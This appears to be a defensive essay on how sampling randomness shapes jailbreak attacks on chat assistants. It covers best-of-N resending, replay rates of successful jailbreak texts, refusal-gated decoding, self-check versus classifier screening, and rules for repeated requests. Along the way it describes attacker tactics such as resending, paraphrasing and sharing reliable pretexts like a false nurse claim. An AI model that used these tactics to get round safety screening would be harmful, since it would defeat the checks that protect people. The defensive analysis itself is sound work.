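In their 2024 best-of-N experiment, Hughes and colleagues also ran their attacks at temperature zero. When they sent the same plain request repeatedly, making 500 attempts achieved little more than making one. Temperature zero made much less difference when the program varied the text. After 10,000 varied attempts, it lowered the success rate, compared with temperature 1, by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between. Temperature zero made the models behave more like system A.

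The researchers then took texts that had produced harmful answers and resent each one 100 times.

| Model | Replays that succeeded at temperature 1 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The paper gives overall averages for temperature 1 that range from 20% to 32% in different places, so the figures for each model are safer to use. At temperature 1, anyone who copied a successful text could expect it to fail on the first try more than half the time, even on the model where such texts were most reliable. These rates are still far higher than a purely random system would produce, since many of these requests had needed dozens or hundreds of attempts to succeed.

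At temperature zero, most texts either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time, which the averages don't show. This helps people who share pretexts, because they can test a text a few times and pass it on only if it works reliably. At temperature 1, even a good text would fail for some of the people who received it. Since these models are old, an operator should run the replay test on the current one.

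### Keeping refusals while randomising everything else

Some products need randomness. A person who asks for ten story ideas does not want the same idea ten times. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, describe a way to keep that variety without also randomising refusals:

1. The model starts a reply at temperature zero.
2. After each token, software compares the draft with a list of ways in which that model usually begins a refusal.
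3. If the draft keeps matching the list, the model finishes it and the user receives the refusal.
4. If the draft stops matching, the software discards it and the model writes a new reply at the normal temperature.

A few tokens are usually enough because refusals are formulaic. On one set of harmful requests, 87 of Qwen 2.5's 91 refusals at temperature zero began with the same four words of apology.

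Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts at temperatures up to 2, a very high setting. Of the requests that the models refused at temperature zero, they still refused 91.9% at temperature 2 with ordinary sampling and 98.3% with the gate. The improvement matters more over repeated attempts. Within ten samples, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal with ordinary sampling, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% with the gate.

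Users whose requests the model didn't refuse waited 2% to 4% longer at the median. Writing a complete draft at temperature zero first would have nearly doubled their wait. A second version of the gate, which reads the model's internal state before the model writes anything, added at most 0.5% to the wait.

The gate missed some refusals because they began in an unusual way, for example by changing the subject or objecting to the question. The share it missed ranged from 2.5% for Llama 3.1 to 20% for Qwen 2.5, though the model still refused most of those requests in its second reply.

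This method can only preserve the decision that the model would have made at temperature zero. If that decision was to help, the method adds no protection, and an attacker can still look for a wording that the model answers at that setting. If the model would have wrongly refused a real nurse, the method makes it harder for the nurse to get an answer by asking again. The method also requires control over how the model generates each token, which the company that runs the model has but a business that rents access to it may not.

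### When the safety decision is random too

Chance always affects which answer the model writes. It can also affect whether the assistant answers at all, if the same model makes that decision as part of its reply. In that case, each time an attacker resends a message, they get a new decision as well as a new answer. A separate screening classifier with fixed settings gives the same result each time it screens the same text.

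In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They turned each of 100 harmful requests into one fixed jailbreak text and sent each text 100 times. In the first design, a published defence called SAGE prompted the model to assess the request before answering it in the same reply. In the second, a separate classifier, LlamaGuard-3-8B, screened the request first.

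The self-check did better than the classifier on single attempts, stopping 99.8% of them compared with 95.6%, but slightly worse on repeated attempts. Within 100 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 12 of the 100 requests against the self-check and 10 against the classifier.

The distribution of successes explains this. Each design faced 10,000 attempts. The self-check let through about 20, spread over 12 different requests. The classifier let through about 440, but they all came from 10 requests, so an attacker who got past it usually did so repeatedly on the same request. The self-check was closer to system B, and the classifier was closer to system A.

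Zhang and colleagues then set the answering model's temperature to zero. The table gives the number of requests, out of 100, that succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, first at temperature 1 and then at zero.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96, then 83 | 97, then 74 | 98, then 86 |
| Self-check in the same reply | 59, then 16 | 12, then 0 | 17, then 1 |
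| Separate language model with a fixed verdict | 21, then 13 | 21, then 17 | 20, then 16 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 9, then 6 | 10, then 9 | 9, then 7 |

Removing the randomness helped the self-check far more than it helped the undefended models or, in most cases, the fixed verdicts. On Gemma and Qwen, the self-check at temperature zero did better than the classifier. A model can therefore be useful as a judge of its own input, but when answers were random the attacker could ask for the judgement again. The pattern was similar on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, though the difference there between the self-check and the separate model could have been due to chance.

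These counts include weak successes. In another run on Gemma, the self-check failed on 15 requests, but only one produced an answer with operationally useful detail. An operator should repeat the comparison with a definition of success that fits the information they are restricting.

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to separate screening from answering, and to use fixed settings for the screening. They measured only the effect on attacks. A second model call takes time and computing, and the classifier may refuse harmless requests that the self-check would have let through. Before switching, an operator can measure the added time and computing, and can check for extra refusals with a set of honest professional questions.

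Always giving the same text the same verdict also leaves an attacker many chances to succeed by rewording. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with plain requests, resending the same text 100 times succeeded for 52 of 100 requests without any defence and 5 with LlamaGuard-3-8B. Paraphrasing succeeded for 69 without any defence and 52 with the classifier. The classifier thus prevented about nine-tenths of the successes from resending but only a quarter of those from rewording.

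### The case for adding noise on purpose

Some security researchers have argued for more randomness because it confuses an attacker who learns from each response. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) pointed out in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that many attacks on image classifiers rely on the output corresponding exactly to the picture submitted. The attacker makes a tiny change to the picture and keeps the change if the classifier becomes less confident. If the defender adds a little random noise to every picture, the attacker will keep some useless changes and discard some useful ones.

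The same thing could happen to someone refining a pretext. Suppose the man with the nurse story adds the name of a hospital and wants to know whether that helps. If each version either always works or never works, he needs to try each only once. If the old version works 2% of the time and the new one 6%, he needs about 370 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An attacker can counter the noise by repeating each query and averaging the responses. Averaging M responses shrinks the noise by a factor of √M, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) measured how well this works in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. On small pictures, one attack failed 48% of the time against noise, but 34% when the attacker averaged ten responses and had ten times the query budget. Successful attacks then took about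 four times as many queries. On larger pictures, averaging cut the failure rate only from 76% to 69% and took three times as many queries.

The benefit of averaging also varied between attacks. With the total number of queries fixed at 10,000, averaging reduced another attack's failure rate on small pictures from 30% to 12%. But it made the first attack slightly worse on larger pictures, because the repeated queries left too few for the search. Noise can evidently hinder this kind of attacker, although some attackers can make the extra queries needed to average it out.

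*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that noise is much less useful against someone who repeats an input. The researchers call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a random classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, it gets N repeats all correct with probability p^N, which falls as N grows. A fixed classifier with the same accuracy does not get worse with repetition. The researchers confirmed this with a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each picture. Against repeated attempts, the random version was less robust than the version that reused the same noise every time, even with 100 copies per vote.

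Replacing random noise with a single fixed pattern can weaken a defence. Against an attacker with full access to the model, one defence kept 88% of its answers correct with random noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Rotating among three fixed patterns restored the 88%. Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness helps against attackers who must search by sending queries, the situation Qin and colleagues studied.

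For an AI assistant, the argument against noise seems stronger. In the image attacks, noisy responses are mostly clues about where to search next, whereas any response from an assistant might be the answer the attacker wants. In the 370 attempts needed to test the old version of the nurse story, the man would expect to get the dosing table seven times. Noise would prevent him from learning which version was better, but he would no longer need to know. It mainly hinders attackers who want a dependable pretext to share, or whose goal is so demanding that no attempt succeeds until the story has improved.

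Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, tried a third approach for image classifiers. Their defence alters the confidence scores to steer the attacker in the wrong direction. It always gives the same response to the same picture, so averaging cannot remove the distortion. Against the stronger of two attacks designed to get around such defences, it failed in 30% of cases, compared with 36% for a defence based on randomness and 41% for an older defence that also misleads the attacker.

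A chat assistant usually returns no confidence scores to distort, and misleading answers would also mislead honest users. An operator can deny an attacker useful feedback more simply by giving the same short refusal whatever is wrong with the claim. If the refusal mentions that the user gave no employer, a liar can learn to add one. But a uniform refusal also gives a real nurse no hint about what is missing, so it should at least include how to verify her job.

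### Four ways to make repetition less useful

An operator who has separated the verdict from the answer can choose among several rules for repeated requests.

| Rule | Effect on resending | Effect on rewording | Effect on sharing a successful wording | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed verdict for each text | Prevents a second chance | Little | Makes the wording more reliable | A wrong refusal stays wrong |
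| One verdict for equivalent wordings | Prevents a second chance | Leaves fewer chances | Makes the whole group of wordings reliable | The software may group different questions together |
| Refusal carried forward on the account | Prevents a second chance on that account | Prevents it if the software recognises the request | Little, because others use their own accounts | A wrong refusal lasts until it expires or someone reviews it |
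| Random delay | Slows it | Slows it | Little | Everyone waits |

The simplest way to keep verdicts consistent is to run the classifier at temperature zero or store its first verdict on each text. Either method can fail if the attacker adds a space or a comma, because the software will treat the result as a new text. A majority vote is less fragile because it lowers the success rate of wordings that rarely work. If a random verdict wrongly accepts a claim 5% of the time, requiring at least three acceptances out of five lowers the rate to about 0.12%. The chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds then falls from 92% to about 6%. The vote requires five verdicts per request, and it raises the success rate of wordings that already work more than half the time, for example from 60% to 68%.

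**One verdict for equivalent wordings.** An attacker who tries 50 wordings gets 50 chances only if the assistant treats each wording as different. If the operator's software sorted the wordings into five groups and gave each group one verdict, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 92% to 23%. An honest nurse would also benefit, because her choice of words would matter less.

Models can give different verdicts on requests with the same meaning. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested small rewordings on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For some requests, such as those for ransom notes, more than 20% of the rewordings changed a refusal to another kind of response, but none did for requests for working malware. Grouping is therefore likely to help most with borderline requests, where an identity claim is also most likely to make a difference.

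Grouping variants of the same request is hard. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that standardised capital letters, spacing and special characters before screening, hoping to reduce an attacker's many variants to one, but all 100 variants of each request remained distinct. An operator would have to compare meanings, for instance by having a model reduce each message to its subject and the type of help requested. If that summary leaves out the claimed job, fifty messages that differ only in job title get a single verdict. The model can make mistakes, so the operator should measure how many known variants it puts in the same group.

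**Carrying a refusal forward.** Many chat products have a button that generates a new answer to the same message, so an attacker who is refused can easily try again. An operator can keep the button for ordinary questions but make a refusal of restricted material apply to the whole account for a day or a month. The attacker then gets one attempt per account at that material. At a 5% success rate, he needs 20 accounts on average, about as many as when accounts are locked after five refusals and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time.

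This rule avoids the main weakness of system A. If chance decides the first verdict separately for each account, a wording that worked for one person will still fail for 19 out of 20 others, and none of them can get a new verdict by resending it. A nurse who is refused by bad luck can't either, so the operator needs to offer her another way to prove her job that a liar can't use, such as signing in through her hospital. Letting the verdict expire also helps her, but if it expires after one day, a patient attacker with one account would succeed after about 20 days on average.

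A random delay changes how long an attempt takes without changing its chance of success, whereas a random verdict can give an attacker the answer by luck. If the wait after each refusal is anywhere from zero to 60 seconds, 50 refusals take about 25 minutes, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than four minutes. A fixed wait of 30 seconds would slow the attacker just as much, but a random wait has the small advantage that the attacker can't tell from the timing alone whether a message triggered extra checks.
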